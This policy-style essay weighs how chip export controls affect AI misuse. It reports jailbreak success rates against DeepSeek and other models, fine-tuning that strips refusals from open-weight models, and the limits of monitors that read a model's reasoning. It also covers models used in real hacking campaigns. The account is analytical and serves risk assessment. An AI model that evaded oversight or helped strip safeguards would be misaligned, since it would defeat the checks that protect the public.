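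A small model can be good at refusing harmful requests. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters, was trained partly on reasoning generated by OpenAI's o3-mini. In the *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025), jailbreaks succeeded against it in 2.1 per cent of attempts, compared with 25 to 67 per cent for four much larger DeepSeek models. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which runs FlagEval, has no obvious reason to favour Microsoft.

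### Does longer reasoning make jailbreaks harder?

In January 2025, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* that giving a model more time to reason often protects it against attacks. They attacked o1-preview and o1-mini while varying how much the models reasoned. For many attacks, the success rate fell towards zero as the models reasoned more, although nobody had trained them against those attacks. For some attacks, extra reasoning didn't help.

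*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found the same benefit in smaller open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the reasoning counted as part of the output, more reasoning made the models consistently less robust.

The two findings are compatible. A model with room to reason can work out the purpose of a disguised request, recall its rules and refuse. But its reasoning may contain harmful information even if its final answer is a refusal. If each thousand tokens of reasoning had a 1 per cent chance of containing something harmful, the chance that it appears somewhere would be about 5 per cent in 5,000 tokens (1 − 0.99⁵) and 18 per cent in 20,000. Companies that run closed models can hide the reasoning from users, but people who run an open-weight model can read all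 of it. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding it isn't complete protection, because some attacks extract hidden reasoning and others target models that use tools while they reason.

A model can recognise a dangerous request and still answer it. In FlagEval's analysis, DeepSeek-R1 identified the subject as controversial in its reasoning on every harmful request tested, yet gave detailed answers to 32 per cent. Phi-4-reasoning-plus also identified the subject as controversial every time, but gave details in 9.5 per cent of cases. R1's reasoning contained risky content in 6.7 per cent of cases, while Phi's contained none.

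DeepSeek-V3.1 allows a cleaner test because the same weights can run with or without reasoning. Jailbreaks succeeded in 34.4 per cent of attempts without reasoning and 25.0 per cent with it, a difference of 9 attempts out of 96. On plain harmful requests, the rates were nearly equal, at 28.3 per cent without reasoning and 26.7 per cent with it. Reasoning helped V3.1 somewhat, but the model remained far easier to jailbreak than Phi.

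*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers an explanation for the difference between models. It finds that extra inference compute adds the most robustness to models that are already robust, and that the benefit grows as attacks look more like situations from training. A model must learn suitable rules before it can apply them by thinking longer. If so, lowering the reasoning effort removes more protection from a well-trained model than from a poorly trained one.

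Whether shorter reasoning weakens a model's safeguards also depends on how the developer shortens it. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) compared several ways of training models to reason more briefly. Most of them worsened at least one of three measures of trustworthiness, including safety and the tendency to make things up, and the measures affected varied by method. One version of Qwen3-8B that learned from preferred answers stayed close to the original model on all three.

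An operator with few chips may have to use both fewer bits and shorter reasoning. Balaji and colleagues tested this combination on 60 jailbreak requests, using the models they had trained on SafeChain. Safety improved with longer reasoning at every precision. With only 512 tokens of reasoning, quantizing to 4 bits cut the share of safe answers from 40 to 10 per cent. Quantizing to 8 bits lowered it by only 3 to 7 points, or about two to four requests. The 8-bit models also generated text about 1.5 times as fast, so they could reason for longer in the same time and make up most of that loss. Using 8 bits with longer reasoning is therefore probably safer than using 4 bits with shorter reasoning.

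### What shorter reasoning does to monitoring

A company that runs a model can have a second program, called a monitor, read the model's reasoning for signs of misuse or deception. Shorter reasoning gives the monitor less evidence. A model that plans a long series of actions in writing may reveal a harmful aim before it takes the first step, but if it answers without reasoning in writing first, the monitor can check only the request, the answer and any actions.

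Shorter reasoning probably hinders monitoring most on difficult tasks, where a model needs to write out intermediate steps and so reveals more of what it is doing. On easy tasks, a short explanation may be enough. Training a model to be brief may also teach it to leave out the steps that a monitor needs. However, shorter reasoning takes less computing power to monitor, so a company short of chips could check more conversations. A jailbreak rate doesn't measure any of these effects, because it counts only what the model finally does.

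Long reasoning isn't always a reliable guide to a model's answers either. FlagEval compared how certain DeepSeek-V3.1 seemed in its reasoning with how certain it seemed in its answer, and found a mismatch in 34 per cent of cases. The answer contradicted the reasoning in only 1.7 per cent of cases. A monitor reading the reasoning could usually have predicted V3.1's answer, but could have predicted less reliably how certain that answer would seem.

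A company that runs a closed model can hide the model's reasoning from users and still let a monitor read it. With open weights, whoever runs the model also controls the monitor. An honest hosting company can watch for misuse by its customers, but a criminal with a private copy has no reason to monitor their own use.

### The safeguards of Chinese models

DeepSeek's models have done badly in jailbreak tests since they first attracted attention. Fortune (2025) reported that researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and all of them worked. The success rate against OpenAI's o1-preview was 26 per cent.

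In September 2025, the US government's CAISI published its own tests of three DeepSeek models. The most secure of them, R1-0528, complied with 94 per cent of malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that CAISI ran downloaded weights instead of using DeepSeek's online service, so the test left out any filters DeepSeek might apply to its customers. That is the right test for a model that anyone can download, but it may underestimate the protection on DeepSeek's website.

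CAISI's report was also openly political. It called Chinese models "adversary AI", according to South China Morning Post's *Tech war*, and the commerce secretary used it to warn against relying on them. But FlagEval, a Chinese project, also found DeepSeek's safeguards weak, although jailbreaks succeeded less often in its tests of the same R1-0528, in 39.6 per cent of attempts. The two tests used different jailbreaks and judges, so CAISI's 94 per cent applies to one common technique and isn't a general measure of how often the model misbehaves.

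CAISI's 2026 scores for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 measure the models' abilities, so they don't show whether the gap in safeguards has narrowed. The gap hasn't narrowed much for V4-Pro, at least. *Security Stress Test* reports that FAR.AI, a research organisation, tested V4-Pro through DeepSeek's own service and defeated its safeguards in 98 to 100 per cent of attempts in every subject. Any filters DeepSeek ran on that service made little difference. Other Chinese developers' safeguards may be stronger or weaker.

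### Are chips to blame?

A shortage of chips explains little of this weakness, because teaching a model to refuse takes very little computing power. DeepSeek could have doubled the final stage of V3's training for about $10,000 in computing. Developing good safety examples and hiring people to attack the model cost more, but they mostly require staff and money rather than chips.

In FlagEval's tests, jailbreaks succeeded 66.7 per cent of the time against DeepSeek's V3 model from March 2025 and 34.4 per cent against V3.1, released that August. Both models answered without reasoning. They are the same size and share a design, so the improvement probably came from how DeepSeek trained the later model. The Llama experiments in *Beyond Shallow Alignment* are stronger evidence that training affects resistance to jailbreaks, because they changed only the final training and reduced the success rate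 of attacks on the StrongREJECT benchmark from 34.3 to 1.2 per cent.

CAISI also criticised DeepSeek's models for censorship. If DeepSeek can train its models to avoid politically sensitive subjects, it can presumably train them to avoid other subjects too, but it seems to have given this less priority. It also has less reason to invest in refusals than a company that sells a closed model, because it publishes its weights and users can remove the refusals. Phi shows that an open-weight developer can still choose to build strong refusals.

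Chips may matter more for safeguards that run alongside a model. Llama Guard 3, which classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe, has 8 billion parameters. V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token, so running Llama Guard 3 on every token V3 processes or generates would add about a fifth to V3's arithmetic. A developer that already has customers on a waiting list might be reluctant to use that much computing power for checking. Smaller filters would need less, though, and the developer could run them only on suspicious conversations.

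Scarce chips could also affect safety indirectly if a company struggling to keep up uses all its spare staff and computing power to make its models more capable. That is plausible, but the pressure comes from competition as much as from export controls. If the controls were eased, a developer wouldn't necessarily use the extra chips to improve safeguards.

### Why people can remove open-weight safeguards

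*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes how publishing a model's weights takes control away from its developer. Users can switch off any filter outside the model and retrain the model to change its behaviour. The developer can't take copies back or see how people use them. When OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o too flattering, it restored the previous version. It couldn't have done the same for its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month.

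Removing a model's refusals is much easier than teaching it a new subject, because the model already has the knowledge. Kharinaev and colleagues tested a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusals removed. Linguists rated 37 per cent of its answers unsafe, compared with 7.4 per cent for the original. But both versions averaged 73.9 on a multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, so the modified model could still tell safe behaviour from unsafe but acted on the difference less often. Quantizing the original Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits had raised the unsafe share by less than half a percentage point.

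Larger models can also lose their safeguards. *RefusalGuard* (2026) exposed several models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, to ten harmful training examples. With standard training, the models, including the largest, rarely refused requests afterward, and attacks on them often succeeded. The paper's own training method kept refusals high, but a person who wants a harmful model has no reason to use it.

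Such small changes take very little computing power compared with the original training run, so limits on training chips can't prevent them. Hardware restricts who can alter the largest models, such as Kimi K3, because their weights don't fit in a home computer's memory. But once one person with access to a suitable server has made the change, everyone else can download the result. Casper and colleagues report that people have already published thousands of text models with safeguards disabled.

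The accidental effects of quantization therefore hardly matter to someone determined to misuse an open-weight model. They matter more to ordinary users and businesses, who expect a compressed model to behave like the one its developer tested.

Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive retraining, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining on enough data can undo any of them, so the realistic aim is to make attackers need a lot of both. The most promising approach is to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training text, so that an attacker has to teach the model that knowledge instead of just removing a refusal. This approach seems to work better for whole areas of science than for habits such as refusing. It is much harder where the same knowledge serves attack and defence, as in computer security.

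Filtering the training text needn't take many chips. One method that Casper and colleagues describe used less than 1 per cent of the compute of the training run that followed, though it also discarded many harmless documents. Another team's filtering was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. Developers have to decide whether to filter before the main training run, because removing knowledge from a model that has already learned it is difficult.

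## Does a less capable model mean less misuse?

A less capable model can do fewer harmful things, but criminals may still prefer it to a better one if it is cheaper and nobody can revoke their access. Misuse depends on what a model can do, who can use it without effective safeguards, and how many copies they can run. In several hacking campaigns that researchers described between July and November 2026, the attackers used Chinese models that were months behind the most capable models.

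Running many copies of a model can make up for a lack of skill. If a model succeeds against a share p of its targets and its operator tries N of them, the expected number of successes is N × p. A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time gets into 10 of 500 targets on average, as many as a flawless model gets into with 10 attempts. But if the task is beyond the model, p is zero and extra copies don't help. Weaker models are therefore most useful to people who have many easy targets and lose little when an attempt fails.

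They can also be much cheaper to run. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at a long simulated attack costs $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. One attempt with Opus 4.5 therefore costs as much as 71 with V4-Pro, though V4-Pro didn't get as far.

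### Who gets a capability first

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how dangerous capabilities should spread as computing gets cheaper. They describe a model's performance as

performance = a(h(i))

where i is the money spent on training, h converts money into FLOP, and a converts FLOP into performance. Better chips improve h and better methods improve a. Over time a given level of performance costs less, which they call the access effect, and a given sum of money buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe (2020), in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency*, had earlier described the same two effects for training data.

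The cost can fall steeply. Training a program to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But the same improvements also help the companies that spend the most, so those companies usually stay ahead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that they will generally be the first to encounter a dangerous capability, and that many others will have it later. Governments and defenders can use the time in between to prepare.

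Events in 2026 fit this prediction fairly well. In April, Anthropic, one of the best-funded developers, announced Mythos Preview, which was far better at attacking computers than earlier models. Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.3 in August. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on software flaws in 12 per cent of attempts, compared with 14 per cent for Mythos. The leading developers had meanwhile made further progress. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 attack scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a separate test that was not identical.

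The prediction is less accurate about how capabilities spread. Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, and they treat published weights as an additional route to access. That route has since become very important. Training DeepSeek-V4-Flash took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take a server with eight H100s about 25 years. Even if methods became three times as efficient each year, it would be about three years before that server could train an equally good model within a year, but its owner could download V4-Flash and run it immediately.

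Open-weight models are also widely used. War on the Rocks' *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks* (2026) reports that Chinese models' share of the world's AI workloads rose from 1 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent at the end of 2025. People have downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than 700 million times. Nearly all of this use is presumably harmless, but it means anyone who wants such a model can easily get one, along with software and advice for running it.

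### Fraud and propaganda

Models well below the frontier are probably good enough for most fraud and propaganda. A fraudulent message has to be fluent and believable, and many open-weight models can write one. Beyond that point, a better model adds little to the result, a kind of limit that Pilz and colleagues call a practical performance ceiling. The first claim is an inference from what the task requires, not from a count of frauds by model.

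Generating enough text is not a serious obstacle either. Zand and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter model on a single B200 and got about 4,100 tokens a second, enough for more than a million 300-token messages a day. Fraudsters also have to reach victims and collect the money without getting caught, and a better language model helps less with that.

Propaganda has similar requirements. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick describe a Chinese military request for a DeepSeek model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. The request shows that a military buyer thought the model was worth trying, but it doesn't show that the propaganda would persuade anyone.

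Misuse could come to require more capable models where attackers and defenders compete directly. If banks and email companies use frontier models to detect fraud, messages that get through today may stop working, and fraudsters may need better models. Keeping up a false identity for weeks also requires a more capable model than writing one message. A heavily compressed model might fail at it, because compression reduces performance most on long tasks.

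### Cyber attacks and the time to prepare

AISI's test The Last Ones simulates a company network of about 20 machines. To take it over, an attacker must complete 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Opus 4.6. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

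The simulated network is an easier target than a well-defended company. Nobody monitors it, it lacks some common security software, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access to them. The models also got further when AISI let them use more tokens, up to the test limit of 100 million, so an attacker with more chips could probably achieve more with the same model.

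Open-weight models lag further behind on this network than on short tasks. On 70 short tests of particular skills, GLM-5.2, released in June, matched models four months older, but on the network it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a frontier model in this field. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the average for Opus 4.6, which came out five months earlier.

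If the lag of four to seven months applied to Mythos Preview too, an open-weight model of similar ability would have appeared between August and November 2026. AISI warned that past lags couldn't predict whether open-weight developers would reproduce April's jump. GLM-5.3's score in Anthropic's test suggests that they reproduced part of it within that lag, but Irregular's results suggest that GLM-5.3 still has trouble with long attacks.

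A head start of a few months is most useful to organisations that can use the stronger model and have enough staff to act on what it finds. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. If one of them finds a flaw in a widely used program, the program's maker can release a fix to every customer before attackers have a comparable model. But customers still have to install the fix, and many take far longer than seven months.

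### Which models attackers have chosen

The best-documented case is a hacking campaign in August and September 2026 against at least 19 organisations, including semiconductor suppliers, defence bodies and human-rights groups. *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, attributes the campaign to one person or a small team, probably collecting intelligence for China. The attackers used free software that lets a model choose and carry out one action after another. They often gave it little more than a web address and a one-line goal.

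The attackers ran 13 operations with GLM-5.2, 8 with V4-Flash and 4 with V4-Pro. They started with the cheaper V4-Flash and seem to have switched to V4-Pro when V4-Flash failed against a target, which suggests that capability still mattered to them. Neither company's models refused. The attackers got into or took data from 10 of the organisations, mostly through well-known weaknesses such as poor passwords and old, unpatched flaws.

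Unit 42 concludes that AI increased the number of attacks but not their sophistication. In terms of N × p, the models let a few people greatly increase N, and a modest p was enough because enough organisations were poorly protected. In at least one case, a person also helped by supplying shared passwords in advance. The result is weak evidence about the value of a longer lag, because the victims could have fixed most of these weaknesses long before any model could exploit them.

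Other, less detailed reports support the same conclusion. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek's models against organisations in Asia. Bloomberg's *China's Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reports that state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI for routine tasks and to develop malware, though the increase may have other causes too. *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that the security company CrowdStrike said in October that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

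These cases show that attackers don't need frontier models to succeed against poorly defended organisations, but they don't show that attackers in general prefer lower-tier models. Most of the cases involve Chinese or Chinese-speaking attackers, who might choose Chinese models for convenience as well as for price or weak safeguards. Researchers also learn about attacks mainly when the attackers are careless or the victims notice, so a skilled group with a better model could be missing from the record.

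Defenders can use the same open-weight models. Metz reports in *A hacking competition shows the power of China’s approach to AI* that the security firm Tenzai used Z.ai's models to help it win a three-month contest to find flaws in the networks of banks, airlines and government agencies. Experts he cites expect more attacks soon but think that defences will improve over time. Better defences seem more likely for companies that can hire a firm like Tenzai than for small organisations that don't install updates.

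### Biology

Capability matters more in biology than in fraud, because a nearly correct laboratory procedure may produce nothing, and running more copies of a model doesn't do the physical work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with that work. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that together model virus production, using a harmless virus. Half could use the internet without AI, and the others could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

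Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. Of the participants with AI, 69 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 per cent of the others. The group with AI also got further in 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

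Too few people finished for the main comparison to be very informative. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit from these models unlikely, but a moderate one remains possible.

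The trial also can't show what later models would do. The mid-2025 models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences and materials, and newer specialised systems make fewer such errors. Participants may also have used the models poorly, since 40 per cent of those with AI never uploaded an image, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial tested only beginners, and trained biologists are better at spotting a model's mistakes.

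Written tests suggest a much greater benefit than the trial found. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that the best models exceed its PhD-level baseline on open-ended questions by up to 60 per cent. AISI also found them better than PhD-level experts at solving laboratory problems. But a person can know what went wrong and still lack the practical skill to fix it.

The trial may be more informative about today's downloadable models than about the frontier. Frontier models have improved a great deal since GPT-5, which participants could use for the last two weeks of the trial. CAISI found DeepSeek-V4-Pro about as capable overall as GPT-5. If V4-Pro is also about as useful in a laboratory, it would probably give beginners modest help, but CAISI didn't test that.

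Some biological tools need so little compute that limits on large clusters don't affect them. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about three days. AlphaFold has many medical uses, but they warn that similar tools could help someone design a weapon. For such tools, controlling access to data, laboratory equipment and made-to-order DNA is more practical than controlling access to chips.

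### Military use

Chinese military units have sought both open-weight models and restricted American chips, and many of the tasks they describe need only modest computing power. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of the military's 2023 and 2024 requests to suppliers, many of them for help with command, intelligence and targeting. The requests show what the armed forces wanted, but not always what they received or whether it worked.

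McFaul and Bresnick describe a wide range of requests. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, drafting documents and analysing flight paths. Another wanted to use one to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third wanted to connect DeepSeek's models to a training system for cyber attacks. In May 2025, a military laboratory asked for 16 H100s to run research with a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. At 16 bits per parameter, the larger model fits on two H100s.

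The evidence on chips is harder to interpret. Costello (2026) analysed more than 3,800 procurement records in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* and concluded that the controls caused delays and shortages but did not stop China's military, the PLA, from getting advanced chips. But the records don't show whether the controlled chips arrived, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*. Military units and academies requested particular chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half the requests were for A100s or A800s. Some of those requests may predate the controls.

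Purchases are better evidence than requests. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and says that buying through these institutions obscures links to the military and intelligence services. Fifty-six chips would fill seven servers, which is plenty for running open-weight models but far too little for training a large one. According to The Jerusalem Post, Reuters also found military affiliates using Nvidia chips, but couldn't determine whether the affiliates had bought them before the controls took effect.

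Much of this work can use domestic chips instead. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of military documents from a six-month period with requests for tools based on DeepSeek's models. One of the largest contracts went to a company whose systems mainly use Huawei processors. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* reports that Reuters also found military affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips.

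Drones and vehicles may have to run models on board because an enemy may jam the connection to a data centre, and these models have to be small because power is limited. They are suitable for recognising objects, combining readings from several sensors and keeping a drone working after it loses contact. Planning a large operation, simulating a new weapon or analysing a country's entire intelligence traffic may need a data centre.

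Some Chinese claims about field use are doubtful. Cheung and Lau cite experts at a military academy who consider DeepSeek's R1 too large for small vehicles and recommend the "more compact" V3. But R1 and V3 both have 671 billion parameters, so neither would fit on a small drone. The experts may have meant one of the much smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1. They also report that V3 sometimes proposes overly aggressive target assignments. Other military researchers complain about variable response times and tests too small to give reliable results.

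McFaul and Bresnick argue that chip controls still matter because the military relies on models from commercial developers, so slowing those developers also slows the military. This argument is plausible for systems that need the best available model, but weaker for translation or object recognition, where an existing model may be good enough. Testing and installing a military system can also take years, so a commercial model that arrives three months late may not delay it.

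### What chip controls can reach

The November 2026 limit on renting chips to Chinese companies equals about 94 servers with eight H100s each. The table compares the limit with some other uses, assuming training lasts 60 days and runs at 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed.

| Use | H100s |
|---|---|
| Running DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 4 bits | about 3 |
| Running a trillion-parameter model at 4 bits | 8 |
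| **Limit for one foreign data centre** | **757** |
| Training DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 1,200 |
| Training DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 4,700 |
| Training Grok 4 | about 240,000 |

Hacking on the scale that Unit 42 described is far below the limit. V4-Flash's weights take up about 142 GB, which leaves nearly 500 GB free on a server with eight H100s. Even if each session needed about 5 GB of cache, as much as a million-token conversation with V4-Pro, the server could hold about 100 sessions at once. The attackers ran only 25 operations in total. People can also buy access to open-weight models by the token, so they may not need their own server.

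The rule isn't aimed at independent criminals, and one outside the restricted countries could pass a data centre's ownership checks. Pilz and colleagues suggest that cloud companies should also monitor suspicious activity and shut down harmful models. That could catch some misuse on rented chips, but not on chips the criminal owns.

Limits on chips affect large training runs much more. A developer limited to 757 H100s would need more than a year to train V4-Pro. It could still complete V4-Flash's main run in about 97 days, not counting earlier experiments. V4-Flash is one of the models the attackers in Unit 42's case used. So the limit does more to hold back the next frontier model than to prevent another small, efficient one.

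Chip controls can also affect misuse that requires running many copies of a model. Chinese police are testing DeepSeek's technology in video surveillance, according to Cheung and Lau. Analysing faces, vehicles and crowds from many thousands of cameras in real time takes far more chips than running a few hacking agents. The controls could make such a system more expensive or force the police to watch fewer cameras. The controls would have less effect if Huawei could supply enough chips, since surveillance mostly requires inference rather than training.

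### What a delay is worth

Export controls can give defenders more time even if they don't permanently prevent any misuse. By the earlier formula, doubling the American advantage in compute adds about three months to the Chinese lag. If that applied fully to cyber capability, defenders would have seven to ten months instead of four to seven. They would get this extra time with each new generation of models, as long as the gap lasted.

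How much this helps depends on how quickly defenders can act. A software company can sometimes fix a serious flaw in days. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, controlling laboratory equipment and preparing for outbreaks take much longer, and a better model may not find a cure for something that a weaker one helped to design. Three extra months therefore help computer security considerably but probably help much less in biology, where the possible harm is greater.

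The main objection is that a delay doesn't affect models people already have, since developers can't recall published weights. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4 will still be available even if China never imports another Nvidia chip, and better software may make them more useful to attackers. A delay can also end suddenly, because a single developer anywhere can publish a stronger model.

Chip shortages may encourage companies to publish model weights. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops* that openness helps Chinese developers stay close to the frontier despite limited compute, because wide use leads to improvements, which lead to more use. A company that can't serve all its customers also loses less by letting others host its model. If export controls strengthened these incentives, they would delay new capabilities but make them available with fewer safeguards once they arrived. This effect is hard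 to measure because Chinese companies have other reasons to publish weights, such as winning customers abroad.

Decisions about publishing model weights may therefore matter more for small-scale misuse than decisions about chips. The United States has no general control on weights, but China proposed some restrictions in October 2026. Ding and Anderson report that China's draft export ban would cover AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, and might also restrict the use of "world-leading" language models abroad.

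Chinese developers have already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, which lets it monitor the full model's users and cut them off. Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive cyber abilities of Hy4 and Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing them. How well this works depends on whether the companies left the relevant material out of the main training or only trained the models not to use those abilities. Retraining could probably undo the second approach.
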